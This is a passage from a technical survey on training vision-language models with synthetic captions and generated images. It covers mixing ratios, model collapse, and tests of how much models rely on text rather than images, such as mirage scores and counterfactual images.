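Fusion keeps the name and the description together, but a text-only rewriter can also carry over a wrong name from the alt-text. Gemini wrote the long captions for TIPSv2 from the image, the alt-text and PaliGemma's caption, so it could have caught such errors. Cao and colleagues don't measure how often it did, or how many names from the alt-text its captions kept.

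Fused captions are also long, and the results with joined captions in the Recap-DataComp-1B experiment suggest that using only long text is risky. Fusing texts is less crude than joining them end to end, but the encoder may still be able to match the image using the description and not the name. Alternating fused captions with short ones that contain the name would, in principle, reduce that risk.

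### Captions from several viewpoints

A developer can also try to make the synthetic captions more varied. In *Role-SynthCLIP*, Huangfu, Wang and Wang (2025) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe each image in five roles. An observer reports fine details, an interpreter explains the context, a compositional analyst describes the layout, and the other two roles cover the story a scene implies and the feelings it evokes. A smaller model, trained to imitate GPT-5's judgements, removed captions that didn't fit the image or the role.

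CLIP was fine-tuned on captions of one million images. The table compares the smaller version of the resulting model with other models. Scores are in per cent, and the retrieval score is the average for MS-COCO, Flickr30k and Urban1k in both directions.

| Model | Retrieval | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 58.9 | 68.3 |
| CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning | 71.2 | 55.1 |
| Long-CLIP | 69.5 | 66.8 |
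| Role-SynthCLIP | 77.0 | 64.8 |

Much of Role-SynthCLIP's lead over Long-CLIP comes from Urban1k, where the captions are long and model-written. On Flickr30k image retrieval, it scored 73.3%, slightly below Long-CLIP's 73.7%. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by 5.8 points in average retrieval with the smaller version of CLIP, but by 1.8 points with the larger one.

The roles seem to help beyond varying the wording. With the larger model, average retrieval was 80.4% with the five roles and 77.7% with captions from several generic prompts. Removing any one role lowered the average by between 0.3 and 1.1 points, with the largest drop for the observer and the smallest for the emotional role. The five roles are prompts for different information about the image, whereas the 20 personas in Brack and colleagues' experiment mainly changed the style and made an image generator follow its prompts less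 well.

However, the captions can still omit names, because all five roles use only the image. ImageNet accuracy fell below the original CLIP's for both model sizes. Huangfu and colleagues didn't test a version that also kept some alt-text, which would have shown whether the two kinds of variety complement each other.

### Multimodal language models

A ratio chosen for an image-text encoder may not suit a multimodal language model, because the language model has to write the caption instead of recognising it. Its loss covers every token, so the rest of a long caption still matters even if it contains one or two easy cues. In the CLIPS experiments, the encoder's retrieval accuracy tended to improve as the decoder had to write longer text, even though shorter text worked better for the contrastive loss. This is only indirect evidence about the quality of the written text, because retrieval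 accuracy measures the encoder.

Names in the training captions also affect encoders and language models differently. An encoder can use "Siesta Key" as one more way to match a beach photograph with its caption. A language model trained to write "Siesta Key" below a photograph of an ordinary beach learns to state a location that the picture doesn't establish, and may do the same for other beaches. CLIPS partly avoids this by giving its decoder the alt-text as an input, so the decoder can copy a name instead of guessing it. A developer could do the same when training a multimodal language model, but should also include images without alt-text, or the model may learn to rely on text that users won't provide.

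A multimodal language model can also benefit from synthetic captions through its image encoder. Liu and colleagues replaced the original CLIP in a version of LLaVA-1.5 with their own encoder, trained on both kinds of text. Scores rose on eight of nine measures. On POPE, the test of object hallucination, the score rose from 83.8 to 86.7. The two encoders had trained on different images, so the recaptions may not explain all of the improvement.

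In the Xray-Visual experiments, even the best source of web text depended on the use. Adding MetaCLIP, a curated web dataset, improved captioning when encoders were trained for multimodal language models, but reduced performance on internal retrieval tasks.

### Why no ratio carries across tasks

The table lists what each study tried and what worked best. Percentages are shares of original text unless the row says otherwise.

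| Study | Model type | Ratios tried | Best ratio and measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* | Image-text encoder | 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 | 40% for average retrieval; 100% for ImageNet |
| The same study | Image generator | Eight, from 0% to 100% | 75% for FID with short prompts; 10% with long ones |
| *i1* | Image generator | No original text; 0% to 100% long captions | 0% to 20% long for short prompts; 60% to 100% long for rewritten ones (GenEval) |
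| Liu and colleagues (CLIPS) | Image-text encoder | 60%, or both texts for every image | Both texts, for retrieval and ImageNet |
| Cao and colleagues | Image-text encoder | 33%, 50%, or both texts for every image | Both texts, with long and short synthetic captions, for retrieval |
| *Xray-Visual Models* | Image and video encoder | Several weightings of captions and hashtags | Equal weights, across its benchmarks |
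| Huangfu and colleagues | Image-text encoder | 0% only | No comparison |

Much of the disagreement arises because the tests use different kinds of text. Zero-shot ImageNet classification uses short texts that contain class names and resemble alt-text. MS-COCO retrieval uses one-sentence descriptions, while Urban1k uses long descriptions written by a model. A higher share of recaptions makes the training text more like Urban1k's descriptions and less like the ImageNet texts, so a single ratio can't be best for both.

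The best share of synthetic captions also depends on the captioner, because one that recognises more products, places and species leaves less for the alt-text to add. In one TIPSv2 example, the alt-text for a photograph of a car consists mostly of codes and words such as "wallpaper", while Gemini's caption identifies a Mercedes-Benz AMG GT Roadster. The Recap-DataComp-1B captions came from an 8-billion-parameter language model with CLIP as its image encoder, so the best ratio for them may include more alt-text than a current captioner needs.

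The quality of the original text has the opposite effect. DataComp-1B was filtered from 12.8 billion web pairs, partly by using CLIP to remove pairs whose alt-text matched the image poorly. A developer who starts from an unfiltered collection would probably do better with a lower share of alt-text, or by filtering before mixing.

A developer should test a few ratios on a small model instead of copying one from a paper. Retrieval changed little between 30% and 80% alt-text in the Recap-DataComp-1B experiment, so runs at 20%, 50% and 80% would be a useful start, along with one that uses both the alt-text and the synthetic caption for every image. The tests should include both short texts with names and long descriptions, in roughly the proportions users will supply. The original alt-text is worth storing even if the first model doesn't use it, because recaptioning the images can't recover a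 name that was never visible in them.

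## Training on generated images and over repeated rounds

Recaptioning photographs changes only the text. If a developer also generates the images, the training data will reflect the image generator's biases, which checks on the text can't detect. For example, if the generator draws every chef in a tall white hat, facing the camera in front of a blurred kitchen, a model trained on these images can learn to identify chefs by the hat. It may then fail to recognise a chef in a T-shirt carrying boxes.

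The hat is a shortcut because it appears with one subject and not with others. A texture that appears in every image can't help a contrastive model tell captions apart, and neither could the constant code in Bleeker and colleagues' experiment. The texture still causes distribution shift, because real photographs don't have it. In *PolyGen*, Brusini, Sbrolli and colleagues (2026) compared images from four generators with MS-COCO photographs and found less fine detail in all four generated sets. They caution that the effect of this difference on training needs further study.

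### Synthetic captions and synthetic images compared

In *SynthCLIP*, Hammoud, Itani and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on synthetic captions paired with synthetic images. The language model Mistral-7B generated captions of up to 15 words, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated an image for each one.

The language model wrote about a narrow range of subjects, which limited the variety of the generated images. When Hammoud and colleagues prompted Mistral without specifying a subject, it always wrote about nature. When they gave it broad topics such as "wild animals", most of the captions were about leopards, and changing the prompt or the sampling settings didn't help. They therefore gave it one concept at a time from a list of about 500,000, then sampled the captions so that common concepts didn't crowd out rare ones. Sampling at random instead lowered retrieval accuracy by 2.7 points.

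The scenes around each concept mattered even more. In one test, replacing Mistral's captions with fixed templates like the ones CLIP uses for classification reduced image retrieval accuracy from 33.9% to 2.9%.

To separate the effect of synthetic captions from that of synthetic images, Hammoud and colleagues started with CC3M, a set of about three million web images with cleaned alt-text, and replaced one half of each pair at a time:

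- Real images with captions written by LLaVA raised text retrieval by 19.5 points and linear probing by 6.5, but lowered zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by 2.5. (Linear probing trains a simple classifier on the encoder's image features.)
- Generated images with the original captions brought smaller gains overall, and none in few-shot classification, which gives the classifier only a few examples of each class.

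Replacing the captions clearly helped more, but replacing the images also helped a little. An image generated from alt-text may match that text better than the original photograph did, which could have outweighed the harm from the shift in appearance.

Generated images don't always match their prompts either. In one example, Stable Diffusion left out a bench that was in the prompt. Training on captions that LLaVA wrote for the generated images improved image retrieval by 9.6 points over training on the original prompts. Developers who generate images should therefore caption them afterward instead of assuming that the prompts describe them.

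#### How much real data the synthetic pairs replace

The table compares encoders trained on real pairs, fully synthetic pairs and a mixture of both. CC12M is a larger web collection, of which 8.8 million images were still available. All scores are percentages.

| Training pairs | Linear probing | Few-shot | Image retrieval | Text retrieval | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3M real (CC3M) | 63.3 | 74.2 | 33.7 | 42.9 | 14.9 |
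| 3M synthetic | 63.7 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 46.0 | 9.5 |
| 8.8M real (CC12M) | 76.7 | 84.9 | 58.9 | 71.7 | 33.6 |
| 20M synthetic | 74.6 | 83.4 | 59.0 | 75.7 | 28.0 |
| 30M synthetic | 75.0 | 84.9 | 61.7 | 77.1 | 30.5 |
| 8.8M real and 11.2M synthetic | 78.7 | 87.0 | 64.7 | 79.6 | 39.1 |

With three million pairs, models trained on synthetic data did about as well as those trained on real data, or better, on everything except ImageNet. Hammoud and colleagues attribute the ImageNet gap to the difference between generated and real images, but much of it seems to come from the choice of concepts. When they limited the concepts to the 40,000 that appear in CC3M's captions, ImageNet accuracy rose from 9.5% to 12.6%, which closed more than half of the gap. With 40,000 concepts chosen at random, accuracy was 9.2%.

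Matching the average performance of training on the 8.8 million real pairs required 30 million synthetic pairs, about 3.4 times as many. Generating the synthetic pairs took about 313 GPU-days.

The mixture did best on every measure. It scored 11.1 points higher on ImageNet than training on 20 million synthetic pairs, which is the fairest comparison because the two sets are the same size. Training on 30 million synthetic pairs and then on all of CC12M gave an average relative gain of 9.3% over training on CC12M alone.

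Synthetic pairs can also fill gaps in real data. Hammoud and colleagues chose ten classes that never appear in CC12M's captions, including "x-ray" and "sandcastles". An encoder trained on synthetic pairs that covered these classes recognised 60.0% of real images of them, compared with 44.2% for an encoder trained on the same number of CC12M pairs. The test was small, but it suggests that generated images are useful for subjects missing from the real data.

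A mixture introduces a new cue, because an encoder could use an image's appearance to predict whether its caption is Mistral's or web text. As with partly replaced alt-text, this cue provides at most one bit of information, so the risk in contrastive training is small.

### Spreading the images over several generators

PolyGen tries to reduce the influence of any one image generator's quirks by using four generators. The two older ones, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2, produce more varied images but follow prompts less closely than the other two, SDXL-Turbo and SANA.

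Newer generators don't always make better training data. On 5,000 MS-COCO captions, SDXL-Turbo scored 87.9 on TIFA, which tests whether images match their prompts, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 78.7. But SDXL-Turbo had a worse FID (32.6 against 23.0), so its images as a set were less like real photographs.

Brusini and colleagues kept the total number of images at 500,000 and varied the number of generators and the number of images per caption. With four images per caption, there are only 125,000 captions. All four images then count as correct matches for their caption in training, each with a target probability of one quarter.

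In the table, ImageNet accuracy is the share of images for which the right class is among the model's top five answers. The overall gain is the average relative improvement over the first row on five tasks, including few-shot classification. The first row represents the SynthCLIP approach, which uses one Stable Diffusion 1.5 image per caption.

| Images per caption | Generators | Linear probing | Image retrieval | Text retrieval | ImageNet | Overall gain |
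|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 49.1 | 11.6 | 15.9 | 8.15 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 48.9 | 12.8 | 17.6 | 8.92 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 49.8 | 14.8 | 19.4 | 9.56 | 14.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 48.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 9.86 | 19.0% |

Most of the 19.0% gain comes from having several images per caption, since using one generator gave a 14.1% gain. With four images per caption, going from one generator to four added 3.8% in relative terms. The starting scores are low, so small absolute gains look large as percentages. Image retrieval, for example, rose by 4.5 points, or 39%.

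Using a variety of generators has a modest but fairly consistent benefit. Brusini and colleagues found that adding generators improved retrieval at every number of images per caption they tried, but lowered linear probing scores each time. They also report that, with one image per caption, mixtures did better than individual generators, so the gain is less likely to have come only from adding newer models that follow prompts more closely.

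#### Does variety remove the generators' fingerprints?

Brusini and colleagues explain the gain with their generator-invariance hypothesis. If several generators draw the same caption, the images differ in texture and share only the subject, so the encoder learns to rely on the subject. They think linear probing does worse because a simple classifier can exploit low-level textures that the encoder has learned to ignore.

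Their results cast doubt on the second part. In some runs, they added a loss that pulls together the encoder's representations of images with the same caption. Linear probing accuracy fell from 49.8% to 45.2% even when all the images came from one generator, so differences between generators can't have caused that drop. Accuracy fell by 12.4 points on flower species but by only 2.4 on a test of textures. The encoder probably discarded details that vary between images with the same caption, such as the exact kind of flower, and some tests need those details.

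A developer who uses several generators should assign them to captions at random. If one generator produced all the street scenes, the texture of its images would predict the word "street" and become the kind of cue the method is meant to remove.

Pairs of images that should differ in one detail need a separate check. Brusini and colleagues generated images from a caption and from the same caption with one detail changed, then asked a vision-language model to choose the kind of change from six options. It chose correctly for 37% of the pairs from SDXL-Turbo and 25% of those from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The vision-language model also makes mistakes, but many of the pairs probably didn't show the intended difference.

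### Training an image generator on generated images

Image generators are more likely than encoders to pick up these patterns, because they learn to reproduce the whole image, including any texture that all the training images share.

In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) tested how much synthetic training data a text-to-image model can tolerate. They trained six models on mixtures of recaptioned ImageNet photographs and images from FLUX.2-klein-4B, another image generator. They then had each model generate ten images for each of 2,000 prompts and measured variety with DIV-LPIPS, which is higher when images from the same prompt look less alike.

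| Share of synthetic images | FID (lower is better) | DIV-LPIPS (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 8.0 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 7.2 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 15.0 | 0.47 |

Aubin and colleagues found that image variety stayed the same with up to 75% synthetic images in the training data and fell only when no real images were left. FID, for which lower is better, was best at 75% and then doubled. Adding synthetic images also improved the match between images and prompts.

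Keeping a quarter of the data real was therefore enough to preserve the full variety in this test. A smaller share might also be enough, since the test included no mixes between 75% and 100% synthetic. The result comes from one generator and from ImageNet's limited range of subjects. DIV-LPIPS also compares only images for the same prompt, so it can't show whether the model has lost whole subjects.

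Aubin and colleagues were more cautious with their own dataset of 103.8 million images. About 13% of the images are synthetic, made by three generators, and every image is tagged with its source. They didn't test the effect of the synthetic share at that scale.

Such tags are worth keeping because images collected from the web may already be synthetic. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found generated images in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. A developer who counts all web images as real could overestimate how much real data a mixture contains.

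### When a model trains on its own output

In the experiments above, the generators stayed fixed. If a model trains on its own output and then generates the next training set, its errors can build up from round to round. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse.

In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) ran ten such rounds with two models, starting from 1,000 MS-COCO images and their captions. They trained BLIP-2 on captions it had written for the photographs, and Stable Diffusion on images it had generated from the human-written captions. One half of each image-caption pair therefore stayed the same throughout.

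Stable Diffusion's images became less varied when it trained on generated images. The spread of their CLIP representations shrank four times as fast as when the model trained on real images. Colours became more saturated and background details vanished. The images matched their captions better, partly because they lost objects that the captions didn't mention.

The rising saturation also seems to have changed the content of the images in a way the captions didn't specify. After ten rounds, the model generated more women for prompts about ten occupations, even those for which it already generated mostly women. When Hu and colleagues lowered the saturation after each round, the shift reversed for most of the occupations.

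BLIP-2's captions instead became more varied, with about 200 more distinct words than after training on human captions. The model's perplexity rose sharply, and its grammar got worse. The captions' alignment with the images improved until the third round on one measure and the fifth on another, then declined. Checking only alignment over the first three rounds would therefore have suggested that the model was improving.

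#### What slowed the decline

The table shows quality after ten rounds. BLEU-4 measures how many four-word sequences a caption shares with human-written ones, so higher is better.

| Training data in each round | FID of images | BLEU-4 of captions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own output | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| Own output, from two sampling settings | 241.3 | 0.024 |
| Own output, relabelled by a frozen model | 223.1 | 0.032 |
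| Own output and that of another frozen generator | 194.2 | 0.071 |
| Relabelled output, with both models training | 312.5 | 0.009 |
| Output of the original model, never updated | 242.1 | 0.039 |

In relabelling, a frozen captioner writes a new caption for each generated image, or a frozen image generator produces a new image for each generated caption, so that the new half of the pair matches the generated one. When the captioner and image generator both kept training, they did worse than either did alone, because neither gave the other a stable reference.

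Adding another frozen generator (Flux.1 for images, MiniCPM for captions) helped most. The added generators never trained on the declining output, so they reduced its share of the data as well as adding variety. The result therefore doesn't show that variety itself is responsible.

More computation during generation also helped. Stable Diffusion builds an image by removing noise in steps. In the first round, using more than 50 steps made little difference to FID, but after ten rounds, the runs with more steps had better images. A developer who checks only the first round could therefore choose too few steps for repeated rounds.

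The last row of the table is a control in which the model trained for just as long on synthetic images, all generated by the original version of itself. Its FID was 242.1, only 11 points better than with repeated rounds. Most of the damage to images may come from prolonged training on a small synthetic set rather than from feedback between rounds. Feedback had a larger effect on captions, lowering BLEU-4 from 0.039 to 0.017.

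The experiment used 1,000 pairs and older models, and several caption results differ by less than their reported spread. It is more useful for showing which measures to watch than for predicting how fast performance would decline in a large training run.

### Why real data prevents total collapse

Sampling alone can remove rare outputs. Suppose an image generator draws a hairless cat for 1% of prompts that ask for a cat. If it draws 100 cats for the next training set, there is a 37% chance that none are hairless. In that case, a model trained only on those images has no hairless cats to learn from, and later rounds of training on generated images can't restore them.

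Seddik and colleagues analyse this process for a simple language model that predicts the next word by counting which words followed the same context in its training data. Let S be the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible next words, which is the chance that two independent draws give the same word. If each round trains only on n words drawn from the previous model, the expected value after m rounds is

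S_m = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m × (1 − S_0)

The chance that two draws differ, 1 − S, is therefore multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n in each round. For two equally likely words, this chance starts at 0.5. After ten rounds, it falls on average to 0.17 with 10 samples per round, but only to 0.495 with 1,000.

Eventually the model always produces the same word, which Seddik and colleagues call total collapse. The average number of rounds this takes grows at least as fast as n and at most as fast as n². Each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability.

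The theory explains only part of what happened to Stable Diffusion. In the theory, sampling errors have no preferred direction, but the images became steadily more saturated. The formula also can't predict how quickly image generators lose variety, because its n counts samples for a single context. A caption with one image has an n of 1, even though image generators share what they learn between similar captions.

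#### Adding real data to every round

Now suppose each round trains on the same N real examples plus n synthetic ones. A word that makes up a share r of the real data then makes up at least r × N / (N + n) of the training data, whatever the synthetic examples contain. If a quarter of the training data is real, a word with a 50% share of the real examples can't fall below 12.5% of the training data. Total collapse is therefore impossible in this model as long as the real data contain more than one word.

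Staying close to the original distribution is harder. In the example, the word could still lose three-quarters of its share. Seddik and colleagues estimate that, to avoid the risk of collapse, a model should use considerably less synthetic data than real data.

This is much stricter than the 75% synthetic share that worked for Aubin and colleagues, but they trained their models once, on images from a separate generator that had learned from other data. Seddik and colleagues consider a model that trains repeatedly on its own output. A developer who plans only one round can reasonably use more synthetic images than one who plans to repeat the process.

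#### Different meanings of "collapse"

Researchers disagree on what counts as collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2023), who introduced the term, described collapse as having an early phase, in which rare outputs disappear, and a late phase, in which almost all variety is gone. Hu and colleagues instead measure collapse by loss of quality, using FID and BLEU-4.

BLIP-2 collapsed under Hu and colleagues' definition because its captions became less like human ones, but it was moving away from collapse under Seddik and colleagues' definition because its vocabulary kept growing. Hu and colleagues use this result to challenge the common belief that collapse always reduces variety.

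Which remedy a developer would try depends on the definition they choose. Sampling more randomly could restore variety to an image generator that draws nearly the same picture each time, but it would probably make BLIP-2's ungrammatical captions worse. In Hu and colleagues' tests, intermediate settings gave the best quality in the first round and tended to hold up best over ten rounds. A developer who runs repeated rounds should measure variety and quality separately after each round, against the same set of real images and human-written captions.

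## Testing the trained model for reliance on text and for shift

Checks on the training data can miss a shortcut, and a model may not learn every shortcut in the data. The trained model therefore needs its own tests, each of which changes one part of the input and measures how the answers change. A developer can withhold the image, swap it for another, show images that contradict common knowledge, change the wording or layout, and replace synthetic images with real ones. This list starts with the easiest tests, which need no new images or questions.

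### Withholding the image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, define a model's mirage score on a benchmark as

mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image

A model that gets 48% right without the images and 64% with them has a mirage score of 0.75. The score is one minus the image reliance that Palacios and colleagues use.

The mirage score is hard to interpret without the chance level. If a model scores 64% with the images and guesses at random without them, its mirage score is 0.39 on four-option questions and 0.78 on yes-or-no questions, even if the text contains no cues. Subtracting chance from both accuracies gives a fairer score. In the first example, with four options, the corrected score is (48 − 25) / (64 − 25) = 0.59.

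Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on three general and three medical benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99% and were generally higher for the medical ones. One medical benchmark, VQA-RAD, has yes-or-no questions, so guessing alone would produce a high score.

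The paper also claims that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. Every mirage score would then be above 0.5, but counts from another of its experiments are inconsistent with this. Without images, Gemini-3-Pro correctly answered 335 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy test. Its accuracy was therefore 32.1%, compared with 68.8% with images, which gives a score of 0.47. The counts may come from a separate run. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the same experiment gives scores between 0.63 and 0.75 on three benchmarks.

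#### What a high blind score can mean

A high score can come from real knowledge, from cues in the test, or from test questions that leaked into the training data. To show how strong the cues can be, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it outscored all the leading multimodal models they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score without the images on that benchmark therefore reflects the questions more than a model's ability to interpret X-rays.

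A high mirage score also doesn't show that a model can't use images. When the researchers removed every MMMU-Pro question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, 428 of 1,730 questions remained. With the images, the models got 67% to 73% of those right, so they could use an image when the text wasn't enough. On the 240 MicroVQA questions that remained after the same filtering, they got only 15% to 23% right, which is close to chance for five options. These low scores are limited evidence of a visual failure, because the filter may leave unusually hard or faulty questions.

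#### How to ask without the image

The prompt affects how well a model scores without images. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when it was given the ordinary prompt. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. Asadi and colleagues think that a model reasons differently when it proceeds as though an image were present, and can then exploit patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. They compared the two prompts on only one model, and the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so other explanations remain possible. Still, a developer should use the ordinary prompt, since an instruction to guess may hide some of the reliance on text. The prompt should also omit the benchmark's name, because including it raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks where they tried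 it.

Refusals need to be counted separately because a model that declines to answer without an image gets a low blind score but may still rely on the text whenever an image is present. The mirage rate is the share of responses that describe a missing image without expressing any doubt. On 200 questions with no images, the leading models' mirage rates averaged more than 60%.

### Swapping the image

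A missing image is an unusual input, so a model may treat it differently from a normal question. Swapping in a wrong image avoids this. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave models 1,000 questions from ten domains, each with four inputs:

- the right image
- a black image
- a wrong image from the same domain, such as a different chest X-ray
- a wrong image from another domain

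Another model judged the responses, using a caption of the image that the tested model had received. A response to a wrong input counted as a mirage unless it pointed out the problem or described the wrong image accurately. Before any extra training, the ten tested models had mirage rates of 45.0% to 88.2% on the three wrong inputs. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models on 19,004 samples.

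Such a failure doesn't prove that a model ignores the right image when it has one. Ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so a model doesn't learn from them to decline. After training the connection between the image encoder and the language model, Ahmed and colleagues trained on 3,000 questions with all four inputs, using a refusal as the target answer for the three wrong ones. Mirage rates fell to between 2.9% and 18.1%, and most of the remaining errors involved wrong images from the same domain.

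The trained models also refused some valid questions. Across four runs, one model declined to answer 3.5% to 25.0% of questions paired with the right image. A low mirage rate is therefore good only if the model still answers valid questions.

Wrong images from the same domain are hard to judge because some partly fit the question. Two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 for black images. A swap is easier to score when the correct answer for the replacement image is known. If the original photograph shows two cups and the replacement shows five, the answer to "How many cups are there?" should change to five. A model that keeps answering "two" is probably relying on the text, though it may also be bad at counting. Testing it on simple pictures of two and five objects would help separate these causes.

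### Images that contradict common knowledge

If a model says that a dog in a photograph has four legs, it may have counted them or remembered how many legs dogs have. Researchers can tell which by showing it a picture of a dog with five legs, and they have built several tests around such images, usually with image generators or editors.

ViLP, a benchmark from Luo and colleagues, has 300 questions with three images each. One image fits the expected answer, and the other two contradict it, for example by showing a soccer ball shaped like a ring. GPT-4o got 66.2% right on the contradicting images and 91.0% on the fitting ones, while people got 98.3% and 99.7%. Without images, GPT-4o scored 92.3% when the expected answer was correct and 0% when it wasn't, so the text strongly suggests one answer.

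Low scores on both kinds of image point to a different problem. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 1.7% on the contradicting images and only 3.0% on the expected ones, because it often wrote long analyses when the prompt required a single word.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered images of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Gemini-2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all scored 100% on the unaltered images but averaged 17.05% on the altered ones, where 75.7% of their answers would have been correct for the unaltered version.

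The images did contain usable information, since a simple classifier counted the legs with 95.3% accuracy from vision encoder features alone. Removing the background also raised the five models' average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1%, perhaps because the models no longer recognised the familiar subject as easily. But prior knowledge doesn't explain every error. The models scored only 22.4% on newly invented grids in which one cell broke the pattern. More than half of their wrong counts followed the pattern in the surrounding cells, a shortcut that uses the image.

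#### Adding a misleading prompt

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *V-FAT*, tested whether misleading text makes these errors worse. V-FAT has 4,026 questions based on about 800 images, at three levels:

- Level 1 pairs an unusual image with a neutral question.
- Level 2 pairs a normal image with a prompt that makes a false claim about it.
- Level 3 pairs an unusual image with a prompt that supports the usual expectation.

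The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the 12 models.

| Model | Multiple choice: level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Open-ended: level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.1 | 78.8 | 95.4 | 80.5 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.5 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 73.5 | 56.0 | 63.3 |
| Seed 1.6 | 62.3 | 69.9 | 50.7 | 57.6 | 62.9 | 44.4 |

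Levels 1 and 3 both use unusual images, so comparing them shows the effect of the misleading prompt. On open-ended questions, all 12 models scored lower at level 3 than at level 1, by 3.0 to 13.3 points. On multiple-choice questions, ten scored lower, but Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored slightly higher. No level pairs a normal image with a neutral question, so accuracy alone can't show how many level 1 errors come from expectations rather than poor vision.

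Wang and colleagues address this by counting how often a model gives the specific wrong answer that the text or common knowledge suggests. Their Visual Robustness Score is

2 × A × R / (A + R)

where A is accuracy and R is the share of answers that avoid the suggested error. Take two models that are both 60% accurate. If one gives the suggested answer 30% of the time, its score is 0.65. If the other does so 10% of the time and makes other mistakes instead, its score is 0.72. Reporting A and R separately is more useful for diagnosis, because the second model may simply have worse vision.

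#### Can examples in the prompt overcome the expectation?

If a model can detect an unusual detail but defaults to the answer its training makes likely, a few solved examples in the prompt might be enough to correct it. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on counting, colour, shape, direction and spatial relations. The main test had 650 images that fit expectations and 510 that contradicted them. The examples in each prompt included both kinds of image and a balanced set of answers where possible, so the model couldn't improve just by learning which answer was common.

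With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on the contradicting images and 2.9 on the others. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on the contradicting images and lost 1.6 on the others. Learning the answer format should have helped with both kinds of image, so this difference suggests that the examples made the models rely less on expectations. Blocking the parts of the image that the models associated with the expected answer also helped. It raised Gemma-4 31B's counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8% without any examples.

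Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less from the method. In the counting task, the two larger models lost 6 to 7 points on normal animals, so the examples may have biased them toward answering with an odd number of legs. Examples also did not consistently help the models count 8 to 16 plain shapes, a task in which common knowledge can't mislead them.

These results conflict with those of Vo and colleagues, who found that examples of altered images didn't help. The two studies used different models and sets of examples, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A large gain from balanced examples is good evidence that the model has the visual ability. A lack of gain is harder to interpret, since the model may lack the ability or may be poor at learning from examples.

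A failure on images that contradict common knowledge is also weak evidence about the synthetic training data, because a language model learns that dogs have four legs from ordinary text, long before it trains on any images.

### Changing the wording or the layout

A model trained on one generator's questions may depend on how that generator words them. To test this, people can rewrite a sample of questions in their own words without changing the image or the answer. A drop in accuracy shows that the wording matters, but it could happen either because the rewrite removed a text cue or because the model no longer understands the question.

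Running both the original and rewritten questions without the image helps to separate reliance on text from shift. Suppose a model scores 70% on the original questions with the image and 50% without it. If it scores 55% and 35% on the rewritten questions, it lost 15 points under both conditions, so it probably lost a text cue. If it scores 55% and 50%, the text helps as much as before, but the model is worse at using the image to answer the rewritten questions.

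Even a plainly misleading sentence can lower one model's accuracy and raise another's. Each ViLP question can begin with a statement that points to the expected answer. Luo and colleagues found that this statement lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on the contradicting images from 41.5% to 35.3% but raised GPT-4o's from 56.0% to 66.2%. They suggest that the statement helped GPT-4o by clarifying what the question was about.

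The answer format can matter more than the wording. At level 2 of V-FAT, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 74.2% on multiple-choice questions and 40.4% on open-ended ones. The options may have hinted at the correct answer, and the open-ended prompts also asked the model to explain the scene under a false premise. A model that will answer typed questions should therefore be tested on them. For multiple-choice tests, another easy check is to change the order of the options, as the Zoox study did. The equivalent for image-text encoders is to move sentences within the captions.

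### Moving from synthetic to real images

The last test uses photographs and questions from the people or setting the model will serve. A model that does well on held-out synthetic data but poorly on this test has a problem with distribution shift. The cause is hard to identify from this result alone, because the images, the wording and the mix of questions may all have changed at once.

A developer can separate the first two by testing every combination of image and question source, while keeping the subjects and question types the same. Suppose the results are:

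| | Generated questions | Questions written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 85% | 74% |
| Photographs | 81% | 69% |

Changing the images lowers the score by 4 or 5 points and changing the questions lowers it by 11 or 12, so this developer should work on the questions first. The developer can then measure the effect of the third change by testing the model on the mix of questions that users ask.

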